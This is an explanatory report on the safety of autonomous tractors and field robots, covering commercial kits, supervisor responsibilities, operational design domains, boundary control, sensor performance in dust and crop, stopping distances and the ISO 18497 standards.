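# Safety of autonomous tractors and field robots in dangerous conditions, and how people and machines share responsibility

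## Autonomous field machines and the work the driver used to do

An autonomous machine drives and works for a period without a person at its controls. Some tractors and harvesters can do this, as can a growing number of small field robots. The sensors, software and computers that steer the machine and control when it stops make up its driving system. A person, called the supervisor, still oversees the work from the edge of the field or through a phone many miles away, and steps in when an alert arrives. An operator controls a machine directly, from the cab or by remote control.

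Large tractors have steered by satellite for years, but with an operator in the seat watching the ground ahead. Systems now on sale run with no one in the seat. These heavy machines pull steel tools through the soil on land where walkers cross, children live next door and colleagues bring fuel. Their safety depends partly on the driving system and partly on people who are somewhere else, and much of the difficulty is deciding what each must do.

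### Machines on sale in 2026

The largest autonomous machines do tillage, the loosening and levelling of soil after harvest or before planting. John Deere sells a kit of cameras and processors for its 8R and 9R tractors and their tracked versions, the 8RX and 9RX. A 9RX weighs well over 20 tonnes without an implement. Sixteen cameras along the roofline cover every direction, and John Deere says that the processor takes about 100 milliseconds to determine whether an area is safe to drive over. The kit raised the working speed by 40%, to 12 mph (19 km/h), according to AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits* (2025). It works only with Deere's own tillage tools, and John Deere (2026) has since added a combination ripper and larger field cultivators to the compatible range.

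AGCO, a rival manufacturer, sells a kit called OutRun through its PTx brand. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026) presents it as a way to do fully driverless tillage with tractors that farmers already own, and Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, calls it a digital driver for simple field tasks. A farm can move the kit from one tractor to another, so the machine it drives has no fixed weight. A tractor fitted with the kit can also haul a grain cart alongside harvesters. PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit* explains that any harvester driver in the field, or a truck driver with the app, can call the cart, so several people may be giving orders to one machine.

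Vineyards and orchards need narrower machines. Deere's 5ML, a tractor of a few tonnes, carries seven cameras and three lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and pulls a sprayer between the rows. AgWeb expected the tractor's autonomy kit to be available in limited quantities in 2026. A light robot can do some of the same work without chemicals. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes autonomous machines that fight vine disease with ultraviolet lamps. Such robots typically weigh hundreds of kilograms. At equal speed, a 400 kg robot carries one fiftieth of the kinetic energy of a 20-tonne tractor, so a collision is far more survivable. However, ultraviolet light strong enough to kill mildew can also injure eyes and skin.

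The UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018) argued for fleets of small robots mainly because heavy tractors compact the soil. So far, the market has instead moved towards kits for big tractors, with a few driverless tracked machines of intermediate size. One is the AgXeed AgBot T2, which the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson leased for his farming programme. Another is Amos Power's 85 hp electric tractor, which Hill describes in *More driverless tech for Amos Power's 85hp electric tractor* (2026).

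Few farms use autonomous tractors yet. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025) described 2025 as the first season in which many farmers saw the technology working at scale. One Deere dealer, RDO Equipment, had seven tractors working 13,000 acres. In an interview for *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026), the dealer's product manager counted roughly 70 days of autumn fieldwork, and the tractors ran for five or more hours on almost half of them. A year earlier, the tractors had stopped so often, and for so little reason, that he would not have believed seven customers would sign up. Some farms have gone further. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that a Kentucky grower now plants 2,000 acres with a driverless retrofit kit. But the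 manufacturers in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* expect the near future to bring mostly hybrids, which a person drives to the field and then leaves to work alone.

### One tillage job, from map to finish

Kramer's interview gives the fullest account of an ordinary job with the Deere system. Someone first maps the field by driving round its edge in a tractor or utility vehicle with a satellite receiver. The recorded line becomes the boundary of the operating zone, which the machine must not leave while it works alone. Tracing the line on a satellite picture would be quicker but less accurate, and driving it also shows that no fence post stands on it. The dealer advises customers to leave awkward corners out of the map and till them by hand.

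An operator takes the tractor to the field, sets up the work plan and automatic turns from the cab, picks a starting point and climbs out. When the operator is about 150 feet (46 m) from the tractor, the phone app shows an option to start. The operator confirms, reads a warning and swipes, and the tractor sounds its horn, flashes its lights and sets off. From the swipe onward, the operator is a supervisor. John Deere says the tractor scans for obstacles before setting off and signals "all clear" if it finds none.

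The supervisor can then leave. A Deere manager in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) suggests driving the combine meanwhile, or going home to sleep until morning. The app shows live video and lets the supervisor change speed or depth, pause the tractor or send it to a chosen point for refuelling. What happens at a protective stop, a stop that the machine makes by itself because it has detected a danger or a fault, depends on the cause:

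- For dust, the tractor waits until the air clears and restarts with no human input.
- For an object that it cannot drive over, it sends five pictures to Blue River, the Deere subsidiary that monitors the machines. Staff there decide whether the tractor can steer round the object or whether somebody has to come.
- For a person or a vehicle, it stays where it is until someone returns to the field.

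When the tractor encounters an object or a person, the supervisor gets an alert with an image on their phone. After the last pass, the tractor can drive to a point such as the field entrance, where a person takes over again.

The accounts differ on who decides what the tractor should do about an object. Kramer's guest first says Blue River gives the go-ahead, then speaks as if the farmer does. In AgriNews, the farmer tells the tractor to go round. Both may happen, at different stages of the product's life, but if the tractor then hits something, it matters a good deal who looked at the picture. At Carbon Robotics, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*, trained staff in a remote operations centre watch the tractors and deal with stops, so the farmer need not be involved. Sabanto, another maker of retrofit kits, is testing a feature that leaves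 the decision to the farm. Sabanto's *Obstacle Detection Override* allows a supervisor to restart the machine remotely even after it has stopped for a person, provided that live video shows the person has gone.

### What the driver did unasked

The Deere manager told AgriNews that the cameras replace the operator in the cab. This is a reasonable claim about watching for obstacles, since the sixteen cameras cover a driver's blind spots and are not affected by fatigue. Drivers also did other work that was not in their job description.

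When a bearing on a disc implement runs dry, it squeals, then rumbles, and can eventually get hot enough to light dry straw. A driver may hear it or smell the smoke, and stop while the repair is still cheap. Roof cameras can't detect the problem until it is visible, and then only if the software can recognise smoke. On soft ground, the driver feels a wheel sink and the engine labour, and lifts the implement before the tractor bogs down. Sensors for tilt, wheel slip and engine load can measure all of this, so a machine could do as well as a person, provided that the manufacturer has written a rule for when those measurements should stop the tractor. The Deere system stops for standing water, but no water is visible when a dry crust covers a wet patch.

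A driver can also anticipate people who have not yet entered the field. One who knows the family, for example, slows down on seeing their dog in the field, because their child usually follows it through the gate. A camera system reacts only once it has detected the child, probably half a minute later.

Manufacturers' descriptions show some of these gaps. Deere acknowledged to Future Farming that the camera system in its second-generation kit does not detect a jammed or blocked implement, which any driver checks for by looking back. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a Deere technology lead includes "job-quality anomaly" and machine health among the triggers for an alert, but does not say which anomalies or how the machine finds them. Claas, a German manufacturer, has kept the driver. Its Xerion 12 steers, turns and avoids mapped obstacles. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's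 *Claas adds driver-monitored autonomy to Xerion 12* describes the driver as there to catch hazards such as unmarked stones, fallen branches and ground too wet to cross.

Human drivers are fallible. Modern cabs are quiet and sealed, so much of the squealing and smoke from a fault never reaches the driver, and many drivers spend long days on the phone. Autonomous machines should therefore be compared with a real driver at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Even that driver, though, could respond to trouble that no engineer had listed in advance. Taking the driver out of the cab protects a person from danger but also removes that ability, and the accident record suggests how the two effects might balance.

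### Which deaths an empty cab prevents

In a rollover, a tractor tips sideways on a slope or at the edge of a ditch, or rears up over its back axle, and crushes the person on the seat. Rollovers have long been the largest cause of tractor deaths in the United States. Removing the driver prevents nearly all of these deaths, since the victim is almost always the driver. The gain is smaller in practice because most of them happen on older tractors without a protective frame, and a frame with a fastened seat belt already prevents nearly all deaths in rollovers. Deere's kit goes on tractors from about 2020 onwards, which have such frames. The old tractors without frames, which most need to be made driverless, will be the last that anyone converts.

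Some run-over victims fall from the tractor or its steps, or climb down and leave it in gear, and some are children who were riding along. Having nobody on board while the tractor works would prevent most of these deaths. Other victims are bystanders whom the driver did not see, and autonomy would protect them only if the cameras detect people better than the driver did. In Great Britain, where cabs or frames have been compulsory for decades, official counts attribute more farm deaths to vehicles striking people than to rollovers, so removing the driver would prevent a smaller share of deaths there than in America.

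Entanglement usually happens to someone who is already outside the cab. In the classic case, the power take-off, the spinning shaft through which a tractor drives an implement, catches the sleeve of somebody clearing a blockage. UK-RAS Network counts the mechanical linkages of large machinery among the most common sources of injury and death on farms, though it gives no figure. Removing the driver does not reduce this risk, and could increase it if a supervisor miles away restarts a machine while a colleague has his hands in it. Tillage is a good place to start with autonomous machines because cultivators and chisel ploughs are dragged through the soil and need no spinning shaft. This advantage does not extend to balers or most orchard sprayers.

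Total risk also depends on how many hours the tractor runs. Kramer's guest suggests that a farmer might drive until five or six in the evening and let the tractor run for another eight hours alone. Suppose the driven day is also eight hours long. The driver is still exposed to rollover for eight hours, while bystanders are now exposed to a moving tractor for sixteen. Unless the driverless hours are safer for bystanders than the driven ones, the total risk on that farm has gone up. They may well be safer, as few people walk across fields at night. The result is different where the machine replaces the driven hours, and different again on public roads, where a hybrid tractor has a person in the seat and all the old risks.

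### Hazard, risk and the safe state

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a spinning shaft or 20 tonnes in motion. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A tractor is the same hazard in an empty field as it is beside a school, but the risk is much higher beside the school. Manufacturers first try to remove a hazard through design, then to protect people from it with a guard or an automatic stop. They must tell users about any risk that remains, which is called residual risk.

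Sabanto's override shifts residual risk from the driving system to the supervisor. Once the supervisor confirms that the path is clear, the machine ignores its existing detections for 60 seconds. The instructions therefore tell the supervisor to study the whole scene first, keep watching for at least those 60 seconds, and visit the field if there is any doubt. They also state that whoever continues accepts responsibility for telling the vehicle it is safe to proceed. During that minute, avoiding a hazard that the driving system used to handle depends largely on one person's attention to a video image.

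Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing harmlessly. After a fault, a machine must reach its safe state, which usually means standing still with the implement switched off. Sabanto's resume button, for example, is disabled if the front camera is not streaming, so a machine with a broken camera cable stays stopped. Functional safety in this sense does not cover dangers that can arise without a fault, such as a working camera failing to pick out a child in tall maize.

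The word "dangerous" covers two different situations. A condition is extreme when the surroundings are rare or harsh, such as dense dust or a steep wet slope, and critical when harm is seconds away. Dust over an empty field is extreme but not critical. A critical condition can also arise in ordinary surroundings, such as when a child runs in front of the tractor on a clear, dry afternoon. Limits on where and when the machine may work alone, which engineers call its operational design domain, are meant to deal with extreme conditions before the job starts, but they help little when a child runs in front of the tractor.

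Who can act also depends on how much time there is. At 12 mph a tractor covers 5.4 metres every second. It would take about eight and a half seconds to reach a person standing 150 feet away, the distance at which the Deere app offers the option to start. Deere claims that its system judges an image in 100 milliseconds, during which the tractor moves about half a metre. Sabanto tells its customers that live video typically loads within 30 seconds, enough time for a tractor at that speed to travel 160 metres. A supervisor with a phone can decide whether to go on working in dust or whether a stopped machine may start again, but only the driving system is quick enough to stop a moving tractor when someone steps in front of it.

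## Deciding where and in what conditions a machine may work alone

A machine's operational design domain is the written set of limits within which it may work alone. It covers the place, the weather, the crop, the task and the people who may be nearby. Nobody has shown the machine to be safe outside these limits, so it should not start there, and it should stop if conditions change to exceed them. A Deere tractor that waits for dust to clear has reached one of these limits.

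Engineers took the idea of an operational design domain from road vehicles. The domain of a driverless taxi might be the mapped streets of one city, in daylight and without snow. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as roads), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic objects (such as cars and pedestrians). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that ASAM's standard requires the manufacturer to define the domain and makes the operator responsible for using the vehicle only within it. On a farm, the operator's duty is much harder to meet than the manufacturer's.

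### Why a road vehicle's limits do not fit a farm

Unlike a car driving down a street, a combine changes how a wheat field looks, turning crop that could hide a person into stubble and loose straw. Each pass of a cultivator also changes the soil, from firm stubble to loose tilth.

A tractor's width, weight and rear view change with the implement it pulls, which may be a 10 m cultivator one day and a sprayer more than 48 m wide the next. One advantage farm machines have over cars is that they rarely exceed 20 km/h and can stop within a short distance.

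Conditions also vary from job to job. Happich, Grever and Schöning (2025), in *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy*, note that soil cultivation usually happens where little or nothing is growing, while harvesting happens in a full crop. Dry soil and straw produce dust, and humid conditions bring mud, water droplets and fog. A limit that suits tillage in August may therefore be useless in the same field in November. In January 2025, when they wrote, the industry had no standard way to describe a farm machine's domain, and each manufacturer defined its own.

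Felske and Redenius, who work for a subsidiary of Claas, proposed a framework with two university researchers that November. It begins with a plain sentence about the job, such as tilling a wheat stubble field. Engineers use that sentence to draw up a table of permitted conditions and a set of imagined scenes, then compare the two. If a scene contains something the table does not settle, they change the table or the scene and compare again.

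Seven layers help them to avoid leaving things out of a scene. Six come from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated cars, and the seventh is new. In a wheat harvest they would contain, for example:

1. **The field:** its shape, its slope and its state, including grain that is too damp to cut.
2. **Infrastructure and surroundings:** a road along the edge, or trees that cast shadows.
3. **Temporary changes:** a fallen tree, or a building site next to the field.
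4. **Objects:** the combine, other tractors, a parked car, people and animals.
5. **Environment:** rain, fog, low sun.
6. **Digital information:** the planned route and tasks.
7. **Process:** the work itself, which permanently changes the other layers.

Engineers describe each change in the process layer by its starting state, trigger and end state. For example, wheat 40 to 60 cm high becomes stubble of 5 to 25 cm when a combine cuts it, and the stubble becomes cultivated soil when a tractor pulls a cultivator through it. Engineers can then set different limits for the uncut side of a field and the stubble a few metres away.

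### The wheat harvest, worked through

Felske and colleagues start with a broad description of the conditions in which the combine may work autonomously. It may harvest at any hour. Trained staff first cut the headland, the strip round the edge where machines turn, so that the combine has a clear boundary to detect. Grain carts and seed drills with drivers may work in the same field, and the supervisor has to coordinate them with the combine. People may be in the field only inside machines. The autonomous function switches off in heavy rain or dense fog, and the engineers expect slope, crop height and soil type to make no difference.

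Six imagined scenes show how much is missing from the definition of the operating domain. One is set in New Zealand and another in Portugal, and since no certificate covers the whole world, the engineers narrow the domain to Portugal. A scene on steep ground leads to a slope limit, and damp grain and humid air lead to moisture limits. The moisture limits protect the crop and the efficiency of the harvest, so a farmer could reasonably ask to override them, but overriding a visibility limit would be a bad idea. A manufacturer would do well to keep these two kinds of limit separate, even though they appear in the same table.

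Felske and colleagues drop the rule that excludes people from the domain. In one scene, a pedestrian with a dog crosses the far side of the field, and in another, spectators with umbrellas gather at the edge. They conclude that nobody can effectively prevent this in normal work, so the domain includes people, whether or not they are holding anything.

That change moves a large part of the responsibility from the farm to the manufacturer. While the domain excluded people on foot, the farm had to keep them out, and a manufacturer could argue that a walker in the wheat was outside the conditions it had designed for. Once the domain includes them, the manufacturer has to show that the combine can detect them. The crop may be 60 cm high, enough to hide a small child or an adult lying down.

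The domain excludes rain or fog that cuts visibility to 25 m or less, and dust that cuts it to 50 m or less. Felske and colleagues compare dense dust to fog but do not explain why dust has the stricter limit. A combine harvesting at 6 km/h takes 15 seconds to cover 25 m, so the fog limit leaves a fair margin if the sensors work out to that distance. Driving in light rain is still acceptable, though the moisture limits may end the harvest anyway.

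The supervisor still has to manage the traffic. The revised table adds a minimum distance between the combine and other machines, so the driving system does not have to predict where they will go. However, the distance appears only as a letter, D, and the limits for slope, grain moisture and humidity are also letters. Felske and colleagues describe their examples as highly simplified. Their method is good for identifying which limits a combine needs, but a manufacturer must find the values by testing.

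### Keeping the machine inside its zone

Place is the simplest part of the domain to specify, since the operating zone can be drawn on a map. Keeping a machine inside the zone takes more care. Suppose a tractor with a satellite receiver in the middle of its roof pulls a sprayer whose 48 m boom extends 24 m to each side of the receiver. If the software compared only the tractor's position with the boundary, the boom could sweep across a neighbouring footpath while the tractor was still inside the zone.

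*Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO 18497-3, 2024) sets out design principles for preventing a machine from unintentionally crossing its boundary. The principles cover boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. In practice, the driving system of the tractor with the sprayer must track where every part of the machine is relative to the boundary, allowing for errors in the satellite position. It must slow the tractor early enough to stop before the boundary. It must also keep checking that its positioning works, and bring the machine to a safe state if it does not.

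The standard covers systems on the machine and the information that should come with it, including residual risks, but not the zone itself. A tractor could therefore meet every principle in the standard and still run over someone inside a zone that the farm had drawn across a public path. A tractor can also roll over inside its zone, and a European annex to the standard marks rollover as "not covered".

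The standard also does not apply to tractors built before its publication in July 2024, or to "systems applied to agricultural machinery and tractors put into use before" that date. The second phrase seems to exclude a new kit fitted to an older tractor, but it could also exclude only kits that were already in use. Deere and AGCO both sell kits for tractors that farmers already own, so which reading is correct affects many of the machines now at work.

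Choosing a sensible zone is largely the farm's job. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) recommends a risk assessment of the site before deciding to adopt the technology. The farm should control access and think about where it puts fuel, fertiliser and workshops, because each gives people a reason to enter the zone. Staff should learn which controls apply before they go in. BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture code of practice* (2023) is a similar document for British owners and operators.

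### Turning a written limit into a check

A person can follow the instruction "Do not work on steep ground", but a machine needs a measurable quantity, a threshold and an action to take when the measurement crosses it. The slope and visibility thresholds below come from a second example by Felske and colleagues, about cultivation. They mention wheel slip as a possible limit but give no number, so the 30% threshold is only an illustration.

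| Limit | What the machine measures | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Tilt of the tractor, or ground height from a map | Above 10% (5.7 degrees) | Keep off steeper ground; stop if the tilt exceeds the limit |
| Visibility | Distance at which the sensors can still pick out objects | Below 50 m | Slow down, then stop until the air clears |
| Wheel slip | Speed of the wheels against speed over the ground | Above 30% | Reduce the load, then stop if the slip continues |

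It is better to find steep ground on a height map before the job and leave it out of the operating zone than to rely on a tilt sensor alone. A cheap sensor can measure tilt many times a second, but it measures the tilt of the tractor, not the slope of the ground. If the wheels are 2 m apart and one drops into a furrow 20 cm deep, the tractor leans by 10% on level ground. The software can ignore such bumps by averaging the readings over two seconds, but at 12 mph the tractor then travels about 11 m before the average catches up with a real slope. The tilt sensor is still useful as a second check in case the map is wrong.

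Visibility is harder to measure because a camera cannot read it directly. The software has to infer it, for instance from how clearly a distant hedge stands out. In the middle of a large bare field, there may be nothing to look at 50 m away, and an empty view can look similar in clear air and in fog. A fog sensor on the roof measures only the air around it. The visibility estimate matters a good deal at tillage speed, when a tractor covers 50 m in just over nine seconds.

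Wheel slip is the share of the wheels' movement that does not carry the tractor forward:

slip = 1 − (speed over the ground ÷ speed of the wheel rims)

If the wheels turn at 12 km/h and the satellite receiver shows 10.5 km/h, the slip is 12.5%, which is ordinary for a tractor pulling hard. If the ground speed falls to 8 km/h at the same wheel speed, the slip is 33% and the wheels are probably digging in. Comparing the two speeds needs no camera and works in the dark, but it detects soft ground only after the tractor has driven onto it.

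A single threshold also tends to make the machine stop and start repeatedly. If dust keeps visibility near the 50 m limit, the tractor will stop at 49 m and set off again at 51 m. Engineers usually avoid this by requiring better visibility for restarting than for continuing, say 70 m for a full minute. They can also add an earlier threshold at which the machine only slows down. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a similar change in research on road vehicles, where the domain, once a static description, is becoming an input to monitoring. A vehicle that detects an approaching limit can reduce what it does before its performance becomes unsafe.

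### Conditions that no check covers

Some operating limits are easy to write but impossible for the machine to check. In the cultivation example, Felske and colleagues exclude people 2 m tall or more because the hypothetical detection software might classify them as trees. This exclusion may describe the software accurately, but it protects no one, because nobody can stop tall people from walking across a field, and software that mistakes them for trees cannot detect that they have broken the limit.

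Other conditions are left out of the table. Felske and colleagues try to guard against such omissions with a strict default that bars the machine from working in any condition the table doesn't list. But when the table allows a category, it allows everything in that category that no other entry excludes. Their wheat table allows soil without restriction, so the machine may work on waterlogged soil over a collapsed drain. One of their six scenes includes an approaching thunderstorm, but the resulting table sets no limits for lightning or wind, only for humidity, fog, rain and dust.

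More careful engineers would catch some of these omissions, but probably not all. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, notes that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. The software learns from examples instead, but the examples also have gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls the learned model an approximation of the domain, so a situation can be inside the domain and still be unlike anything in the training data. One example could be a man sitting on an old well in the middle of a field, as in one of the cultivation scenes. The slope, visibility and slip are all within limits, and the domain allows for people, but the training data may include few people in that position.

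Another program can watch for unfamiliar images and stop the machine when one appears, but someone then has to establish when that program can be trusted. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out detectors based on neural networks because each would need its own training and assurance, and even its own operational design domain.

People are responsible for judging the remaining conditions. Grain Producers Australia expects farms to stop work in adverse weather, and staff to know what may happen when conditions change and how to recognise a machine that is not working as intended. Supervisors should refer new circumstances to management if the site rules do not cover them. This provides a second opinion at a large grain company, but often not on a family farm, where the same person may be both supervisor and manager.

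Whether that person can notice in time depends mostly on where they are. Someone who has just driven the tractor to the field has felt how soft the ground is, seen the sky and passed the neighbour's children at the gate, so they are well placed to decide that the machine should not start. Two hours later, at home, the same person has only the app, which sends an alert when a check fails but not when a condition arises that nobody wrote a check for. Live video might show standing water or a dark sky, but only if the person is awake and happens to look.

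It is therefore reasonable to make the supervisor responsible for everything outside the table at the start of a job, but much less so at three in the morning. The manufacturer can list the conditions that its sensors cannot measure, so that a person checks them before starting the machine. The farm can limit how long that check remains valid. If a storm is forecast for two in the morning, the supervisor can plan a job that ends by midnight.

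## Detecting people, animals and obstacles in time to stop

Detecting a person prevents an injury only if the machine still has room to stop. A tractor at 12 mph needs almost 10 m to stop, so if its cameras first detect a child 8 m ahead, braking will reduce the force of the collision but not prevent it. Every sensor's range must therefore be at least as long as the stopping distance.

### Stopping distance and detection range

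The distance has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A machine's stopping distance is the distance it travels before its brakes act plus the distance it travels while braking. Before the brakes act, the camera has to take an image, the software has to analyse it and the command has to reach the wheels. Assuming this takes 0.5 seconds and the machine decelerates at 2 m/s² on firm, dry soil, a machine moving at 3 mph (1.34 m/s) travels 0.67 m before braking and 0.45 m during it, about 1.1 m in all. At 12 mph (5.36 m/s), it travels 2.7 m and 7.2 m, a total of 9.9 m. If slippery ground limits deceleration to 1 m/s², the braking distance at 12 mph doubles and the total reaches about 17 m.

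The sensors have to reach further than that because a person may be walking towards the tractor. At 12 mph, a tractor takes 3.2 seconds to stop on dry soil, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4.8 m in that time. The table also includes 2 m for clearance and for errors in the measured distance.

| Case | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Distance the person walks | Detection range needed |
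|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mph, dry | 1.1 m | 1.2 s | 1.8 m | 5 m |
| 12 mph, dry | 9.9 m | 3.2 s | 4.8 m | 17 m |
| 12 mph, slippery | 17 m | 5.9 s | 8.8 m | 28 m |

These ranges start at the front of the tractor. A camera on the cab roof may sit 3 m further back, so it needs 3 m more range.

Half a second is a cautious estimate of reaction time for a small machine. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured total delay of 291 to 341 milliseconds on a two-tonne weeding rover. Judging the image took only 14 or 64 milliseconds of that, depending on the software, while the camera took 100 and the data transfer 70. At 1.2 m/s, the rover stopped within 0.57 m with the faster software and 0.63 m with the slower. John Deere's 100 milliseconds for judging an image is likewise only part of a tractor's reaction time.

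### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | Dust, rain and fog | Low sun and darkness | Tall crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Brightness and colour; a pair also gives distance | Blur or hide objects | Glare washes out the image; night work needs lamps | Hides whatever is behind the leaves |
| Thermal camera | Heat that surfaces give off | Dust has little effect; moisture weakens the signal | Works in the dark; sun-warmed ground can match a body | Leaves block the heat |
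| Lidar | Distance, from the return time of laser pulses | Dust looks like an obstacle; rain and fog shorten the range | Works in the dark; direct sun adds some noise | Returns echoes from the crop in front of a person |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from radio echoes | Little effect | No effect | Leaves add clutter; long waves pass through better |
| Contact bumper | Pressure when it touches something | No effect | No effect | Stalks can set it off |

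A colour camera gives the most detail, and software can use that detail to tell a person from a fence post. A stereo pair finds distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions. The nearer an object is, the more it shifts between them:

distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras ÷ shift

For a given error in matching the images, the error in distance grows with the square of the distance, so an object twice as far away has four times the error.

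Thermal cameras work without light, but they rely on a temperature difference between a body and its background. When the two are within 5 K of each other, the difference in radiation falls to 15% or less, according to *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Sun-heated stubble can come within that range of a body's temperature on a summer afternoon and cool out of it by night, when thermal cameras are most useful.

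Dust can appear as an obstacle in lidar data because it reflects the laser pulses. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes two remedies from building sites. The lidar can report the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, because the last echo often comes from the ground or another surface beyond the dust. The software can also discard very weak echoes, since dust reflects little light. It does this only after estimating where the ground is, because removing the points earlier makes that estimate unstable. The filter reduces false obstacles, but a person in dark, wet clothing may also return a weak echo, so engineers who use it should check that it doesn't remove people.

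Thin dust interferes less with sensing. *Air–Ground Collaborative Autonomous Exploration and Mapping Method for Complex Multi-Grain Pile Environments* reports lidar errors below 20 mm at distances of 1 to 8 m in a working granary with about 15 mg of dust per cubic metre. A depth camera's errors grew with distance. The target was a flat board, and 8 m is less than half the detection range a tractor needs at 12 mph.

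Mud on a sensor impairs it more than dust in the air does. *Sem-RaDiff* (2025) shows that a layer of mud blocked most of the view of a camera and a lidar but hardly affected a radar. But the radar missed many objects and raised many false alarms, whether it was dirty or clean. Zhang and colleagues report that radar also has trouble separating objects less than a metre apart, so a worker standing against a trailer may show up as part of it.

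How well radar passes through leaves depends on its wavelength. Common vehicle radars work at 77 GHz, with waves about 4 mm long. At 2.2 GHz the waves are about 14 cm long, and *Viking Hill Dataset* (2026) cites a radar of this kind that detected tree trunks behind two metres of dense undergrowth. But longer waves give a coarser picture, and a child crouching in maize is a much smaller target than a trunk.

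A contact bumper is the simplest of these devices, but it works only at low speed. If the bumper can give way by 30 cm and the machine brakes at 2 m/s² from the instant of contact, it can stop in time only from speeds up to 1.1 m/s (2.5 mph). That suits a slow vineyard robot, but a tractor moving at 12 mph would still travel 7 m after touching a person.

### Combining the sensors

Engineers have long responded to these weaknesses by fitting several kinds of sensor. QUAD-AV, a European project that tested equipment on a Claas tractor, combined stereo cameras, lidar, radar and a thermal camera. *Ambient Awareness for Agricultural Robotic Vehicles* (Reina, Milella and colleagues, 2016) puts the range of stereo cameras at up to 15–30 m, lidar at 30–40 m and radar at 100–150 m. A person drove the tractor during the trials, and the team ran the detection software on the recordings afterwards. The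 project combined the four sensors because none was reliable in every condition. Sensors have improved since then, but that reason still applies.

Software can merge the sensors' raw data, the features it has extracted from each, or their separate verdicts. In the first two approaches, a lidar might supply the position of a cluster of points while a camera identifies it as a person. Merging verdicts is easier to follow, and it shows what engineers gain and lose. Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of people and each give a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent:

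- **Stop if either sensor detects something:** both must fail for a person to go undetected, so misses fall to 0.25%. False alarms rise to about 2%.
- **Stop only if both agree:** false alarms fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to almost 10%.

For detecting people, the first rule is clearly the better starting point. But assuming that sensors fail independently is optimistic, since dust can block a camera and a lidar at the same time. A second camera next to the first would add even less than a lidar. Radar is a useful addition because it tends to fail for different reasons.

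A tractor with many sensors may still lack redundancy. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an earlier autonomous tractor whose front lidar could trip a relay in the safety circuit, with stereo cameras for further detection. Its designers had not arranged the sensors as duplicate channels to raise the safety system's reliability rating. Buyers should therefore ask which sensors can stop the machine on their own and what happens when one fails.

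### What ISO 18497-2 requires

ISO put the final draft of ISO 18497-2, its standard for obstacle protection systems, to a vote in April 2024 and published the standard the same year. The draft states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and stresses that both the manufacturer and the operator must know the limits. It requires designers to guard against four errors: failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it, and misjudging its location.

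The draft gives 28 typical causes of these errors. Many concern weather and light, but others come from the machine itself. When a tractor pitches over a furrow, its lidar can tilt until the beam hits the ground or points at the sky. Part of an implement can block a sensor, vibration can shift the sensor, and another program can slow the processor. Software may also classify grass that the tractor could drive over as an obstacle.

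Designers must also prevent anyone from adjusting the system beyond the manufacturer's limits. This matters on farms, where a customer tired of needless stops may well ask a dealer to turn the sensitivity down. Other principles cover operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures.

A manufacturer cannot prevent every missed detection with sensors that the draft itself describes as imperfect, and the draft's principle on detection sets no acceptable miss rate. Detailed requirements are left to standards for particular types of machine. The draft's annexes on warning zones and detection performance are informative, so a manufacturer can claim conformity without following them. Two tractors could both meet the principles and still detect a person at different distances. Tests can expose such differences. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing*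 (Barrelmeyer, Stiene and colleagues, 2025) notes that part 4 of the standard includes example test procedures for obstacles, one of them in rain and fog.

### Recent measurements on farms

Biardeau and colleagues tried to detect objects that a lidar misses. Their rover, made by the French company Cyclair, carries its lidar 80 cm above the ground to avoid false alarms from the crop, so the lidar cannot detect anything lower. They added a colour camera and trained software to reconstruct normal scenes, using 5,400 images of rapeseed without obstacles. Any part of an image that the software reconstructs badly may be an obstacle, so the researchers don't have to list possible obstacles in advance.

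The detection software was tested on 3,000 images of rapeseed and 7,800 of maize, where the obstacles were plastic sheets, wood, posts, hoses and occasionally people. The better version reached 0.973 in rapeseed, meaning that it scored a random image with an obstacle above a random image without one 97.3% of the time. In maize, which was not in its training data, the figure fell to 0.880. Small shadows also triggered false detections. PatchCore, an existing method from factory inspection, did slightly better in rapeseed and clearly better in maize, at 0.917.

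Neither score is a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on how high the team sets the threshold for stopping, and the results don't include them for any threshold. The images also contain too few people to show much about how often the rover would miss one. Cyclair partly funded the work, and two of the four authors are affiliated with the company.

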